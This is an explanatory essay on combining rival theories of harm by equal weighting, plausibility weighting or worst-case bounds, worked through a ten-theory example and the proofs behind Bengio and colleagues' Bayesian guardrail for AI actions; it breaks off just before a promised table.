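# Combining rival theories of harm: equal weights, plausibility weights and worst-case bounds

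## The question and a worked example

Several theories can fit the available evidence equally well and still disagree about whether an action will cause harm. Regulators, forecasters and engineers face this problem when their models agree about the past but disagree about something nobody has tried yet. They then need a rule for turning several predictions into one decision. One rule is to average the predictions, giving every theory the same weight. Another is to give more plausible theories more weight in the average. A more cautious rule is to use only the most harmful prediction made by any theory that is still plausible. These rules can lead to opposite decisions on the same evidence.

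*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) is about guardrails, which are checks that block an AI system's proposed action when its estimated harm is too high. The paper, published by the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in 2025, presents the problem as a story about a committee. The members are all "wise", meaning that each has a theory of the world and all the theories are equally compatible with the data. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which one. Someone proposes an action, and each member states the probability that harm will follow.

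Suppose the members vote with equal weights, which here means averaging their probabilities. If most of them agree with the member who is right, the committee predicts the harm and can avoid the action. But if the right member is in the minority about harm, the mistaken majority can pull the average down. Bengio and colleagues point out that the committee can still get a guarantee by using the highest probability of harm that any member's theory gives. Because the right member is on the committee, the true probability can't be higher than that.

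Real committee members are not equally wise, so the calculation also accounts for how plausible each member's theory is. This doesn't remove the awkward case. In the abstract of his GS AI seminar talk, *Bayesian oracles and safety bounds*, Bengio asks what can go wrong when an AI system weighs the theories perfectly and the true theory is still "a minority voice" about harm.

### Why theories tie

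Theories can fit all the evidence equally well and still disagree about harm. Philosophers of science call the general problem underdetermination, and it is much older than AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* introduces it with a shopping bill. Someone spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. The bill rules out six oranges, but it doesn't show whether they bought one orange and eight apples or two oranges and six apples.

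The same entry has an example more closely related to harm. Children who play a lot of violent video games might also be more aggressive in the playground. We would expect that correlation if the games cause aggression, if aggressive children seek out violent games, or if bullying at school leads to both. These explanations fit the correlation equally well and differ only in what they predict would happen if somebody intervened. Taking the games away should reduce aggression if the games cause it, but should do little otherwise.

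More data of the same kind may not help. Bengio notes in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, a blog post from early 2024, that even infinite observational data can fit several causal models if the data don't cover all possible interventions. Actions are interventions, so the theories are most likely to disagree about actions that nobody has taken before, which are also the ones where a decision-maker would most like a reliable estimate of harm. Better evidence can break some of these ties, but others may be permanent.

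### Theories, weights and harm

From here on, a *theory* is a complete hypothesis about how the world works, detailed enough to give a probability to any observation and to the harm in question. The *true theory* is the one that generates the observations, and nobody knows which it is. The committee story assumes that the true theory is on the list. If the person who is right never joined the committee, its highest figure is not guaranteed to be an upper bound on the true probability of harm. Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, a plain-language summary of the paper, therefore lists a "sufficiently broad prior" among its assumptions. A later paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), instead judges safety relative to the weighted theories, not the unknown truth.

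Harm is a yes-or-no event specified in advance. The *harm probability* of an action, under a given theory, is the chance the theory gives to that event if the action goes ahead. Bengio and colleagues show one way to calculate it. The theory gives a probability for each state of the world that the action might lead to, and the specification of harm gives the chance that each state counts as harmful. Multiplying the two for each state and adding the results gives the harm probability. If an action has a 90% chance of leading to a harmless state and a 10% chance of leading to a state with a 50% chance of being harmful, its harm probability is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%. Bengio and colleagues leave the hard problem of defining harm well to future work.

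Each theory also has a weight. Its *prior* is its weight before the evidence comes in. The priors can be equal, or they can favour simpler theories, as Bengio's post suggests, by halving a theory's prior for every extra bit needed to describe it in some fixed language. A theory's *likelihood* is the probability it gave to the evidence that turned up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) calls this terminology unfortunate, and it does mislead people, since in ordinary English the likelihood of a theory sounds like the chance that it is true. The chance that a theory is true, given the evidence, is its *posterior*.

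Bayes' rule connects the three. It takes its name from Thomas Bayes, a British cleric whose essay on the subject appeared after his death. For any theory on the list,

posterior = (prior × likelihood) ÷ (the sum of prior × likelihood over all the theories)

The division only makes the posteriors add up to 1. For comparing two theories it drops out, which leaves a form that is easier to use by hand:

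ratio of posteriors = ratio of priors × ratio of likelihoods

If two theories start with equal weight and the evidence is three times as probable under the first as under the second, the first ends up with three times the weight of the second. Only this ratio matters about the evidence, even if the evidence was improbable under both theories.

### Ten theories, one action

Suppose ten theories have equal priors and have fitted the evidence equally well so far. By Bayes' rule, each has a posterior probability of 10%. Nine of them give a proposed action a 0.1% probability of harm. The tenth, the dissenter, gives it 60%.

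An *average prediction* is what comes out when each theory's harm probability is multiplied by the theory's weight and the results are added together. *Equal weighting* uses the same weight for every theory, here one tenth:

(9 × 0.1% + 1 × 60%) ÷ 10 = 6.09%

*Plausibility weighting* weights each theory's prediction by that theory's posterior probability and sums the results. Statisticians call the method Bayesian model averaging and its result the posterior predictive; Fragoso and Louzada (2015) give the formula. At this stage the posteriors are all equal, so plausibility weighting also gives 6.09%.

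None of the ten theories gives a risk near the average of 6.09%. The risk is about sixty times lower than that if one of the nine is true, and about ten times higher if the dissenting theory is true. The dissenting theory contributes 6 of the 6.09 percentage points.

The *worst-case bound* is the highest harm probability that any theory in the plausible set gives, and here that is 60%. Bengio's post sets out the reasoning behind it. If the true theory predicts harm, and the true theory is among the plausible ones, then at least one plausible theory predicts harm. So if a search through the plausible theories finds none that predicts harm, the action is safe to take. (The argument is neat for theories that say flatly yes or no. With probabilities and finite evidence it takes formal proofs to say how far the bound holds.)

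The *plausible set* needs a cutoff, because almost any theory has some small weight and a bound that covered all of them would usually be useless. Bengio and colleagues set the cutoff with a number α between 0 and 1. They rank the theories from highest posterior to lowest and keep a running total of the posteriors. A theory belongs to the set if its posterior is at least α times the running total, which includes that theory's own posterior. If α is 1, only the top theory is in the set. As α gets smaller, the set extends further down the list. The ten-theory example will use an α of 1%. The last theory on the list then needs a posterior of at least 1%, because the running total has reached 100%. Each of the ten theories has a posterior of 10%, so all ten are in the set.

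The last input is the *refusal threshold*, the harm probability above which the decision-maker does not take the action. Here it is 10%. Both kinds of averaging give 6.09%, so a decision-maker who uses either one takes the action. The worst-case bound is 60%, so a decision-maker who uses it refuses. These decision-makers disagree only about how to combine the predictions, since they agree on the theories, the weights, the evidence and how much risk is acceptable.

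### One piece of new evidence

Now a new observation comes in that is four times as likely under each of the nine theories as under the dissenting theory. It might be an instrument reading with a probability of 80% under each of the nine and 20% under the dissenting theory. Probabilities of 8% and 2% would have the same effect, since only the ratio matters.

The priors were equal, so each of the nine now has four times the dissenter's weight. Call the dissenter's share 1. The nine have 4 each, which makes 36, and the total is 37. The dissenter's posterior is therefore 1/37, or 2.7%, down from 10%. Each of the nine has gone up slightly, from 10% to 10.8%. The plausibility-weighted average is now

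(36 × 0.1% + 1 × 60%) ÷ 37 = 1.72%

The combined probability of harm has fallen by more than two thirds, although each theory's own estimate for the action is unchanged. Under the dissenting theory, the chance of harm is still 60%. The observation made that theory less plausible as an account of the world, so its estimate of harm now has less weight.

The worst-case bound, which is the highest harm probability in the plausible set, is still 60%, because the dissenter's 2.7% is above the 1% cutoff. The dissenter stays in the set for any cutoff α up to 1/37. The average changes gradually as evidence accumulates, but the bound changes only when a theory crosses the cutoff. If α had been 5%, the observation would have removed the dissenter from the set, and the bound would have dropped from 60% to 0.1%.

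Equal weighting still gives 6.09% because it ignores how well each theory predicted the new observation. A theory gets the same weight as the others for as long as it stays on the list.

An analyst could also choose the best-supported theory and act on it alone. *Bayesian model averaging*, by Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues, describes something close to this as standard statistical practice, in which analysts select one model and then proceed as if it had generated the data. It warns that the resulting decisions are riskier than the analysts think. In the example, the analyst could choose any of the nine, and the estimate would be 0.1%, about a seventeenth of the plausibility-weighted average. The dissenter would have no effect on the estimate. People who disagree about how to combine theories have already rejected this approach, which leaves three answers to compare.

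| Rule | Before the observation | After the observation | Decision afterwards, at a 10% refusal threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weighting | 6.09% | 6.09% | Take the action |
| Plausibility weighting | 6.09% | 1.72% | Take the action |
| Worst-case bound (α = 1%) | 60% | 60% | Refuse |

The two averages lead to the same decision here only because of where the threshold is set. At a refusal threshold of 5%, both would have meant refusing the action before the observation, but afterwards plausibility weighting would allow it while equal weighting would still block it.

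## What averaging controls, and when it misses a harm

The average of 6.09% in the ten-theory example describes many decisions taken together well. If 1,000 decisions all look like that example and the weights are right, the dissenting theory is true in 100 of them. Harm follows in about 60 of those 100 cases and in about one of the other 900. The total is about 61 harms in 1,000 decisions, which matches the average.

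Weights are *calibrated* when theories with a weight of 10% are true a tenth of the time, and likewise for other weights. With calibrated weights, the average prediction equals the expected true harm probability across all the worlds that might be the actual one. A decision-maker who refuses every action with an average prediction above 10% can then expect harm from at most 10% of the actions that go ahead.

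Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, work out when each of about a dozen rules for combining two numbers gives exactly the right answer. Averaging is right when one of several alternatives holds and nobody knows which. In their example, a claim has a 30% chance of being true if "Cambridge" means the city in England and an 80% chance if it means the one in Massachusetts. If the two readings are equally likely, the claim has a 55% chance of being true. Rival theories of harm fit this case because only one of them is true.

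The average limits how often the true probability of harm can be very high, but it doesn't bound the probability in the actual world, which could be the dissenter's 60%. If the average is at most 10%, then by Markov's inequality, theories that give harm a probability of 50% or more can't hold more than 20% of the weight, because 20% of 50% is already 10%. So an action allowed at a 10% threshold has at most a 20% chance of being one that is more likely than not to cause harm. At a 1% threshold the limit is 2%. That guarantee is enough for an insurer with thousands of small policies, but it is much less useful to someone making a single irreversible decision, who usually can't check whether the weights are calibrated either.

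### The condition for a miss

Suppose there are N theories with equal weights. Of these, k give the action a harm probability of p, and the rest give it almost none. The average is then roughly kp/N, and a decision-maker with a refusal threshold of c takes the action when

kp/N < c

If one of the k theories that predict harm is true, averaging misses the harm, because the action goes ahead although its true harm probability is p. If the weights are unequal, the combined weight of those k theories replaces k/N.

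The formula multiplies the share of theories that predict harm by how strongly they predict it, so averaging is not majority voting. In a show of hands, the nine theories that see little danger would outvote the dissenter at any threshold between 0.1% and 60%. With averaging, the result depends on the threshold:

- At a 1% threshold, the dissenter is enough to block the action. It would still be enough on a list of sixty theories.
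- At 10%, it takes two dissenters out of ten, which bring the average to about 12%.
- At 50%, it takes nine, so averaging can also be harder to satisfy than a majority vote.

The minority problem therefore depends partly on the threshold. A lower threshold catches smaller minorities, but for any threshold c, theories with a combined weight of just under c can give a 100% chance of harm without stopping the action. A lower threshold also blocks actions that carry a small risk under every theory. If all ten theories give an action a 2% chance of harm, it fails a 1% test even though their estimates are identical.

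### Repeating the action

The average is 6.09% whether ten theories all give 6.09%, or nine give 0.1% and one gives 60%. The two cases lead to different results when somebody repeats the action. Suppose they do it 25 times without changing course, and that the outcomes are independent under each theory.

| | All ten theories give 6.09% | Nine give 0.1%, one gives 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of harms | 1.5 | 1.5 |
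| Chance of at least one harm | 79% | 12% |
| Expected harms if the most pessimistic theory is true | 1.5 | 15 |

The 79% is 1 − (1 − 0.0609)^25, which compounds a 6.09% chance of harm over 25 actions. That calculation would be wrong for the second column, where the same theory is true for all 25 actions. The chance of at least one harm is about 2.5% if one of the nine benign theories is true, and practically 100% if the dissenting theory is true. Weighting these by 90% and 10% gives 12%. Nearly all of the 1.5 expected harms come from the case where the dissenting theory is true and about 15 of the 25 actions cause harm.

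In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call uncertainty *epistemic* if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it with more data or better models, and *aleatory* otherwise. When all the theories agree on a 6.09% probability of harm, the uncertainty is aleatory, and each action is an independent draw. When they disagree, most of the uncertainty is about which theory is true, and the same theory is true for every action in a run. Bengio and colleagues calculate that a 10% chance of harm per action compounds to about 93% over 25 actions, the longest run in their experiments. That is correct because they assume the true probability is 10%, but compounding an average prediction of 10% could greatly overstate the risk when the theories disagree.

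Whether the concentrated risk is better or worse depends on the harm. If the first accident ends everything, a 12% chance of one is much better than a 79% chance. An organisation that could absorb one or two accidents but not fifteen might prefer the risk that all the theories agree on.

The result also depends on what the decision-maker counts as one action. Assessed separately, each of the 25 actions falls below a 10% threshold, at 6.09%, and passes. But if the decision-maker assesses them as a single programme and defines harm as at least one accident, the figure is 12% and the programme fails.

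In practice, people learn as they go. A first action without harm cuts the dissenter's weight from 10% to 4.3% and the average probability of harm to 2.65%. A first action with harm is 600 times as likely under the dissenting theory as under the others, so it raises the dissenter's weight to over 98% and the average to almost 60%. A decision-maker who stops after the first harm can expect 0.12 harms instead of 1.5. This is a good argument for small-scale trials, provided the decision-maker can notice and survive the first harm.

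### The Bayesian reply: put severity in the loss

A Bayesian can object that the miss has little to do with averaging, and that the threshold was simply too high for the harm in question. The standard model for this, which Tammet and colleagues use to compare their rules, weighs the cost of a precaution against the loss it would prevent. Applied here, let C be the cost of giving up the action and L the loss if harm occurs. Taking the action has an expected loss of the average prediction times L. The decision-maker should therefore refuse when

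average prediction > C/L

A 10% threshold makes sense if the harm is ten times as bad as giving up the action. If the harm is a thousand times as bad, the threshold should be 0.1%, and an average of 6.09% is about sixty times that. With the threshold set this way, averaging forbids the action without a worst-case rule, even though the chance of catastrophe is small.

This reply is stronger than it may look. If the decision-maker also applies the threshold C/L to the worst-case bound of 60%, the two rules give different decisions only when the harm is between about 1.7 and 16 times as bad as giving up the action. Both rules allow the action below that range and refuse it above. Beyond a factor of 1,000, every theory supports refusing, because even the benign theories' 0.1% exceeds the threshold. So in this example, the rules disagree about moderate harms but not about catastrophes. The range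 of disagreement grows as the dissenting theory loses weight. After the single observation that brought the average down to 1.72%, it extends to a factor of about 58.

The weak point of averaging is the choice of weights. If a harm is 100 times as bad as giving up the action, the threshold for refusing is a 1% probability of harm, and the average crosses it when the dissenting theory's weight is 1.5%. Someone who gives that theory a weight of 10% should refuse, and someone who gives it 1% should go ahead. Because the theories fit the evidence equally well, the evidence can't settle which person is right, and the decision depends on a prior that neither may be able to justify.

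The value of the loss, L, can be equally hard to justify. Engineers can often price a broken turbine, but there is no agreed way to compare the benefits of a new technology with a disaster that kills a large part of the population. When L is very large, the average becomes sensitive to theories with tiny weights, which people have the least reason to trust. Suppose the harm is a million times as bad as giving up the action, one theory gives it a probability of 60%, and the other theories give it no probability at all. A weight of 0.0002% on that one theory would be enough to block the action.

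Putting severity in the loss is the right response for anyone who trusts the weights and the loss. For anyone who doesn't, the problem remains, since the result still depends on both. A worst-case bound requires less precision, because a dissenting theory's exact weight doesn't matter once it passes the cutoff, but somebody still has to choose the cutoff and the refusal threshold.

### Equal weights and the principle of indifference

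When nothing favours one theory over another, equal weights seem like the natural choice. This follows the *principle of indifference*, which gives possibilities the same probability when there is no reason to think one more likely than another. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, credits the principle to Pierre-Simon Laplace, who proposed it in 1774. Gustafsson calls the policy of assigning equal probabilities and then maximising expected utility the Laplace Rule.

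The classic objection is that the answer depends on how you divide up the possibilities. John Maynard Keynes pointed out in 1921 that if you know nothing about the colour of a book, you might give "red" and "not red" a probability of one half each. The same reasoning gives one half to black and one half to blue, which is impossible because the three probabilities add up to more than one. Bas van Fraassen gave a similar example in 1989, about a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm. If you assume every length is equally likely, half of the cubes have sides of 1 cm or less. With as much justification, you could assume every volume up to 8 cubic centimetres is equally likely, and then only an eighth of them do.

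For rival theories of harm, the list of theories has the same effect. Suppose that the nine benign theories are variants of one model, with slightly different settings, while the dissenter is a different model altogether. It would be reasonable to give each family half of the weight and share it out within the family. The average is then

(0.1% + 60%) ÷ 2 = 30%

which is well above a 10% threshold, where the original 6.09% was below it. It also works in the other direction. If somebody adds 90 more variants of the benign model and gives every theory on the list an equal weight, the average falls to 0.7%, and the action now passes even a 1% threshold. Nobody has learned anything about the world in either case. Equal weighting rewards whoever writes the most variants, which is worrying if the people who write the models also want the action to go ahead.

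Splitting a theory into variants does not distort the average if the variants share the original's weight. But then somebody has to decide which theories are variants of each other, which is the kind of judgement about weights that equal weighting was supposed to avoid.

Sinn (1980) defended the principle against rules that need no probabilities, such as Abraham Wald's minimax criterion. Gustafsson defends it more indirectly. He accepts that the Laplace Rule depends on how we divide the possibilities, but argues that every plausible rival does too. To avoid this dependence, a rule would have to give the same answer when a possibility is split into two duplicates. Gustafsson traces this condition to John Milnor, who wrote an early axiomatic study of such choices for the RAND Corporation (*Games Against Nature*, 1951), and shows that it conflicts with other principles that are hard to give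 up. His proof uses a small table, in which higher numbers are better and the second possibility has been split into two parts.

| | First possibility | Second possibility, part A | Second possibility, part B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Option 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Option 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Before the split, options 1 and 2 are mirror images, with payoffs of 2 and 1 against 1 and 2. Someone with no reason to think either possibility more likely should be indifferent between them. If splitting changes nothing, they should still be indifferent afterwards. Options 2 and 3 are mirror images as well, since swapping the first possibility with part B turns one into the other. So all three options should be equally good. But option 3 is never worse than option 1, and in part A it is better. (The argument also assumes that preferences are transitive and that adding a third option doesn't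 change how the first two compare.)

This doesn't make the equal weights in the ten-theory example any less arbitrary, and Gustafsson doesn't claim it does. He considers fixing the division by treating two possibilities as distinct only if some possible option has different outcomes in them. Applied to theories, this rule would merge the nine benign ones only if they agreed about every action anyone could take, not just this one. As he points out, the number of distinct possibilities would probably grow enormously.

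Using the highest prediction prevents duplicates from affecting the result, but it also ignores every other prediction. Ninety more benign variants would leave the maximum at 60%. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proved the theorem behind this in 1951, and Pettigrew (2020) explains it in a simplified form in *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty*. If splitting possibilities makes no difference, and a few other mild conditions hold, then only the best and worst outcomes of each option can affect the choice. Pettigrew thinks this is too restrictive. Suppose the dissenting theory gives two actions the same 60% chance of harm, but the other nine theories give 0.1% for the first action and 50% for the second. The worst-case bound is 60% for both, although nine theories give the second action a far higher chance of harm and none gives it a lower one.

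A maximum is also very sensitive to extreme theories. Adding an eleventh theory that gives a 95% chance of harm, with a weight of 2%, raises the average from 6.09% to 7.9% but raises the worst-case bound from 60% to 95%. People who want to stop an action can exploit this by proposing alarming theories, much as its supporters can exploit equal weighting by adding benign variants.

The plausibility cutoff is supposed to exclude such theories, but it makes the worst-case bound depend again on how theories are divided. After the new observation in the example, the dissenter has a weight of 2.7% and passes the 1% cutoff. If an analyst had split it into three slightly different theories that shared this weight equally, each would have 0.9% and fail the cutoff. The bound would then drop from 60% to 0.1%, while the weighted average would remain at 1.72%. Duplicates among the theories that pass the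 cutoff don't affect the bound, but dividing a theory can still change which theories pass.

### Averaging log-odds instead

So far, averaging has meant averaging probabilities, but forecasters often average log-odds instead. The *odds* of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 60% means odds of 1.5 to 1 and 0.1% means 1 to 999. The *log-odds* are the logarithm of the odds. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) uses the term *linear pooling* for averaging the probabilities, and *logarithmic pooling* for averaging the log-odds and converting the result back into a probability.

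In the ten-theory example, the log-odds are −6.91 for each of the nine benign theories and +0.41 for the dissenter. Logarithmic pooling averages these to −6.18, a harm probability of about 0.2%. Linear pooling gave 6.09%, about thirty times as much. If the dissenter's probability of harm rose to 99.9%, linear pooling would give just over 10%, enough to block the action at a 10% threshold, but logarithmic pooling would give only 0.4%.

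Log-odds stretch the scale near zero, so going from 0.1% to 0.01% is as large a step as going from 50% to 91%. An expert who is very confident that nothing will happen therefore has a lot of influence. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives an example in which the logarithmic pool of 0.1% and 50% is about 3%, where a plain average would be 25%. At the extreme, a single estimate of zero forces the logarithmic pool to zero, whatever the other experts think. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) uses linear pooling partly for this reason.

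There are still good arguments for logarithmic pooling. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) interprets it as averaging the experts' evidence. An expert who gives a probability of 0.1% may have strong evidence for it, and a linear pool with a few less informed people nearly erases that evidence. Logarithmic pooling also gives the same answer whether one updates on new shared evidence before or after pooling. Linear pooling with fixed weights lacks this property, but it has it if the weights are also updated by Bayes' rule.

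The right pooling method depends on what the numbers represent. The blog post *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers two experts who give 1% and 10%, where you would trust either one but don't know which to trust. Logarithmic pooling gives about 3.2%, but the post argues for averaging the probabilities (linear pooling), which gives 5.5%. This agrees with Tammet and colleagues, who find that linear pooling is exact when exactly one alternative is correct. They find logarithmic pooling exact in other situations, such as when two reports repeat the same evidence, or when both sources overstate their evidence by doubling their log-odds. The members of the committee are rivals and one of them is right, so linear pooling is the appropriate average for them, and the 0.2% would be a serious underestimate.

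The effect of this mistake depends on how extreme the predictions are. Tammet and colleagues simulated bettors who divide their money between two outcomes in proportion to the probabilities they calculate. For an ambiguous question like the one about Cambridge, a bettor who used logarithmic pooling instead of the correct average ended up only about 13% behind after a hundred rounds. By the same calculation, a bettor using the predictions from the ten-theory example would end up behind by a factor of nearly three million. Tammet and colleagues also prove that the two kinds of pooling always lead to the same decision when there are two reports and the threshold is 50%. Refusal thresholds for serious harm are usually much lower, so the proof usually doesn't cover them.

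Averaging, logarithmic pooling and taking the highest number can all miss a harm. Suppose a type of accident has a base rate of 1%, and two inspectors independently find different warning signs. Each knows only about their own finding, which raises the probability of an accident to 8%. The average, the logarithmic pool and the maximum are all 8%, so at a 10% threshold the action would go ahead under any of them. But the two findings reinforce each other. For independent evidence with a shared starting point, the formula from Tammet and colleagues multiplies the two odds and divides by the odds of the base rate, which would otherwise be counted twice. The result is a 43% chance of an accident. Each inspector's figure reflects only part of the evidence about the same world, whereas a complete theory would already have taken both warning signs into account.

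## Proofs that a plausible worst case bounds the true harm

A worst-case bound is only reliable while the true theory is in the plausible set. Theories leave the set as evidence comes in, and a run of misleading evidence could push the true theory below the plausibility cutoff. A guarantee therefore needs a proof that the true theory is rarely excluded. The committee story leaves out this risk because the member who is right always stays on the committee.

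Bengio and colleagues give one set of proofs for independent observations and another for observations that can depend on each other in any way. Both assume a countable list of theories, meaning the theories can be numbered one by one even if the list never ends. The true theory must be on the list and have a prior above zero.

### Independent observations

Observations are *independent and identically distributed*, or i.i.d., when they all come from the same distribution and none affects the others, as with repeated rolls of one die. With i.i.d. data, the posterior probability of the true theory approaches 100%, so after some number of observations it remains the highest (Proposition 3.1).

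In the ten-theory example, suppose one of the nine benign theories is true, and an instrument gives one of two readings each time it is used. The first reading has a probability of 80% under the benign theories and 20% under the dissenting theory, and the second has the reverse. Out of ten readings, about eight will favour the benign theories by 4 to 1, and about two will favour the dissenting theory by the same factor. Those two cancel two of the eight, so the evidence against the dissenting theory is 4^6, or about 4,000 to 1. After twenty readings it is typically about 17 million to 1.

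The logarithm of this ratio grows at an average rate per observation called the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how much worse a rival theory predicts the data than the true theory does. The divergence is positive for every rival that makes different predictions, so each such rival eventually loses its weight.

For an infinite list of theories, the proof relies on a theorem that Joseph Doob published in 1949. Doob showed that if you draw a theory at random from the prior and generate data from it, the posterior converges on that theory with probability 1. The posterior may fail to converge on some theories, but their combined prior probability is zero, so a true theory with a positive prior can't be one of them.

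The cautious theory is the one with the highest product of posterior and harm probability. Once the true theory has the highest posterior, the cautious theory gives a harm probability at least as high as the true theory does (Proposition 3.3). If the two theories differ, the cautious theory has a lower posterior but a product at least as high, so its harm probability can't be lower.

In the example, the dissenter's product starts at 10% × 60%, or 6%, and each benign theory's starts at 0.01%. The dissenter remains the cautious theory, and the bound stays at 60%, until the evidence against the dissenter reaches 600 to 1.

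This result has two serious limits. Nobody knows how many observations it takes before the true theory is permanently ahead, so nobody can tell when the guarantee has begun. It also requires every theory on the list to make different predictions about the data, which excludes the permanent ties that made the problem hard. Suppose the true theory gives an action a 60% chance of harm and has a weight of 1%, while a rival with a weight of 99% gives it a 1% chance. If both give the same probability to everything anyone will ever observe, their weights never change. The rival's product stays larger, at 0.99% against 0.6%, so the bound stays at the rival's 1%.

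Bengio and colleagues also call the i.i.d. assumption unrealistic. An AI system's actions affect what it observes next, so its observations are rarely independent.

### Why the true theory rarely loses most of its weight

For general data, a theory assigns a probability to a whole history, and each observation can depend on everything before it. Theories may also remain equally plausible forever. Under these conditions, the true theory might never become more plausible than its rivals, but Bengio and colleagues show that it is unlikely to become much less plausible than them.

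The proof uses the inverse of the true theory's posterior, which is 10 when the posterior is 10% and 100 when it is 1%. Misleading evidence raises this number, but if the data come from the true theory, it never rises on average (Lemma 4.1). A process with this property is called a *supermartingale*.

To check this in the example, suppose that the dissenter is true. Its inverse posterior starts at 10. The next reading has a 20% chance of being the one that favours the benign theories, which would cut the dissenter's posterior to 1/37. It has an 80% chance of being the other one, which would raise the posterior to 4/13. The average inverse posterior afterwards is

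0.2 × 37 + 0.8 × 3.25 = 10

which is exactly where it started. This isn't a coincidence of the numbers. By Bayes' rule, the new inverse posterior has the true theory's probability for the observation in its denominator. Taking the average means multiplying by that same probability, so the two cancel. What remains is the old inverse posterior times a sum of probabilities, and that sum is 1. (If the true theory rules out some observations that other theories allow, the sum can be less than 1, and then the inverse posterior falls on average.)

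The next step uses *Ville's inequality*, a 1939 theorem by the French mathematician Jean Ville. It states that a supermartingale that can't go below zero has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value, and likewise for any other multiple. *On Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Processes via Universal Gambling Strategies* (2022) describes it as a sequential counterpart to Markov's inequality, which gives the same limit for one moment chosen in advance, whereas Ville's limits the chance of reaching that multiple at any point in the future.

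Bengio and colleagues explain it with a share price that never rises on average. If you had more than a 1 in 20 chance of one day selling the share for 20 times what you paid, you could expect to profit by buying it and waiting. That would contradict the assumption about the price.

When the inverse posterior reaches 20 times its starting value, the posterior has fallen to a twentieth of the prior. So there is at least a 95% chance that the true theory's posterior never falls below 5% of its prior. In general, for any accepted chance of failure δ,

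posterior of the true theory ≥ δ × its prior, at all times, with probability at least 1 − δ

This is Proposition 4.2. With a δ of 0.05 and a prior of 10%, the true theory keeps a posterior of at least 0.5%.

The method is standard in statistics. *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (2020) uses the ratio of prior to posterior in the same way, to construct ranges that contain an unknown quantity at every stage of sampling. *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing* (2025) constructs similar ranges from likelihood ratios, an approach it traces to work by Robbins in 1970.

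Bengio and colleagues also show that no better limit holds in general. Suppose one possible first observation has a probability of 5% under the true theory and 100% under its only rival, and the two theories agree about everything after that. If the true theory's prior is 10%, there is a 5% chance that this observation occurs and cuts the theory's posterior to 0.55%, and later observations won't restore it.

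### From a minimum posterior to a bound on harm

The simplest way to use this minimum is the weak bound of Proposition 4.3. If the true theory's posterior is at least δ times its prior, dividing the posterior by δ times the prior gives at least 1. Multiplying the true harm probability by that quotient therefore can't reduce it. Since nobody knows which theory is true, the bound takes the highest product on the whole list:

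true harm probability ≤ highest (posterior × harm probability) ÷ (δ × prior of the true theory)

When all ten posteriors are equal, the bound is (0.1 × 0.6) ÷ (0.05 × 0.1), or 12, which is useless because no probability can be above 1. The bound falls below a 10% refusal threshold only when the evidence against the dissenting theory reaches about 133 to 1. Even if that theory were ruled out completely, the bound would be 2.2%, while the remaining theories all give 0.1%.

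A plausible set does better because it doesn't inflate the harm probabilities. The proofs use the plausible set from the ten-theory example, in which a theory's posterior must be at least α times the running total. This *α-set* contains every theory with a posterior of at least α, because the running total never exceeds 1. For any α above zero, the set is finite even if the list of theories is infinite. If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior, it follows from Proposition 4.2 that the true theory is in the α-set at all times with probability at least 1 − δ (Proposition 4.4). Whenever the true theory is in the set, the highest harm probability in the set is at least as high as the true harm probability (Proposition 4.5).

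This 95% guarantee covers all actions and all times together. A decision-maker can check a million actions without weakening it, because all the bounds hold if the true theory stays in the set.

In the example, δ is 0.05 and each prior is 1/10, so α must be below 0.005, and the original 1% cutoff was too loose for a 95% guarantee. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), the source of the α-set, puts the chance of ever losing the true theory at no more than α divided by that theory's prior. This bound is 10% for a cutoff of 1% and 50% for a cutoff of 5%.

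With α just under 0.005, the dissenting theory can block the action until the evidence against that theory reaches about 22 to 1. Two readings that favour the benign theories bring the evidence to 16 to 1, which leaves the dissenting theory in the set with a plausibility of 0.7%. At that point the plausibility-weighted average is only 0.4%, while the worst-case bound is still 60%. A third such reading brings the evidence to 64 to 1 and removes the dissenting theory from the set.

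If the dissenter is true, the set drops it only if the misleading readings at some point outnumber the others by three. The chance of that ever happening is (0.2/0.8)³, or 1 in 64. This is about 1.6%, well below the theorem's 5% limit, because the evidence moves in large steps and jumps from 16 to 1 straight past 22 to 1. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) notes that statisticians often treat this kind of overshoot as minor and that Ville's inequality is "quite tight" in practice. With many small pieces of evidence, the real chance would be closer to the limit.

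### The pessimistic agent and its mentor

An earlier design defines the plausible set by its total weight. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised AI agent that learns from rewards. The agent selects theories in order of posterior probability, highest first, until their combined posterior exceeds a share β. It then chooses the policy with the highest expected reward under the least favourable theory in this *β-set*.

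Suppose β is 0.95. Before any evidence, nine of the ten theories cover only 90% of the posterior, so the set includes all ten. After one reading of 4 to 1 against the dissenter, the nine benign theories cover 97.3%, so the set excludes the dissenter, which has the other 2.7%. An α-set with a cutoff just under 0.005 would still include it.

Much of this difference comes from the settings. A theory is always in the β-set if its posterior is above 1 − β, so 1 − β has much the same role as α. To guarantee that the set includes a true theory whose posterior might fall to 0.5%, β would have to be at least 0.995.

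The table shows how much evidence against the dissenter each rule requires before it allows the action at a 10% refusal threshold. The last column assumes the dissenter is true and uses Ville's inequality again. For example, misleading evidence of 22 to 1 has at most a 1 in 22 chance of ever building up.

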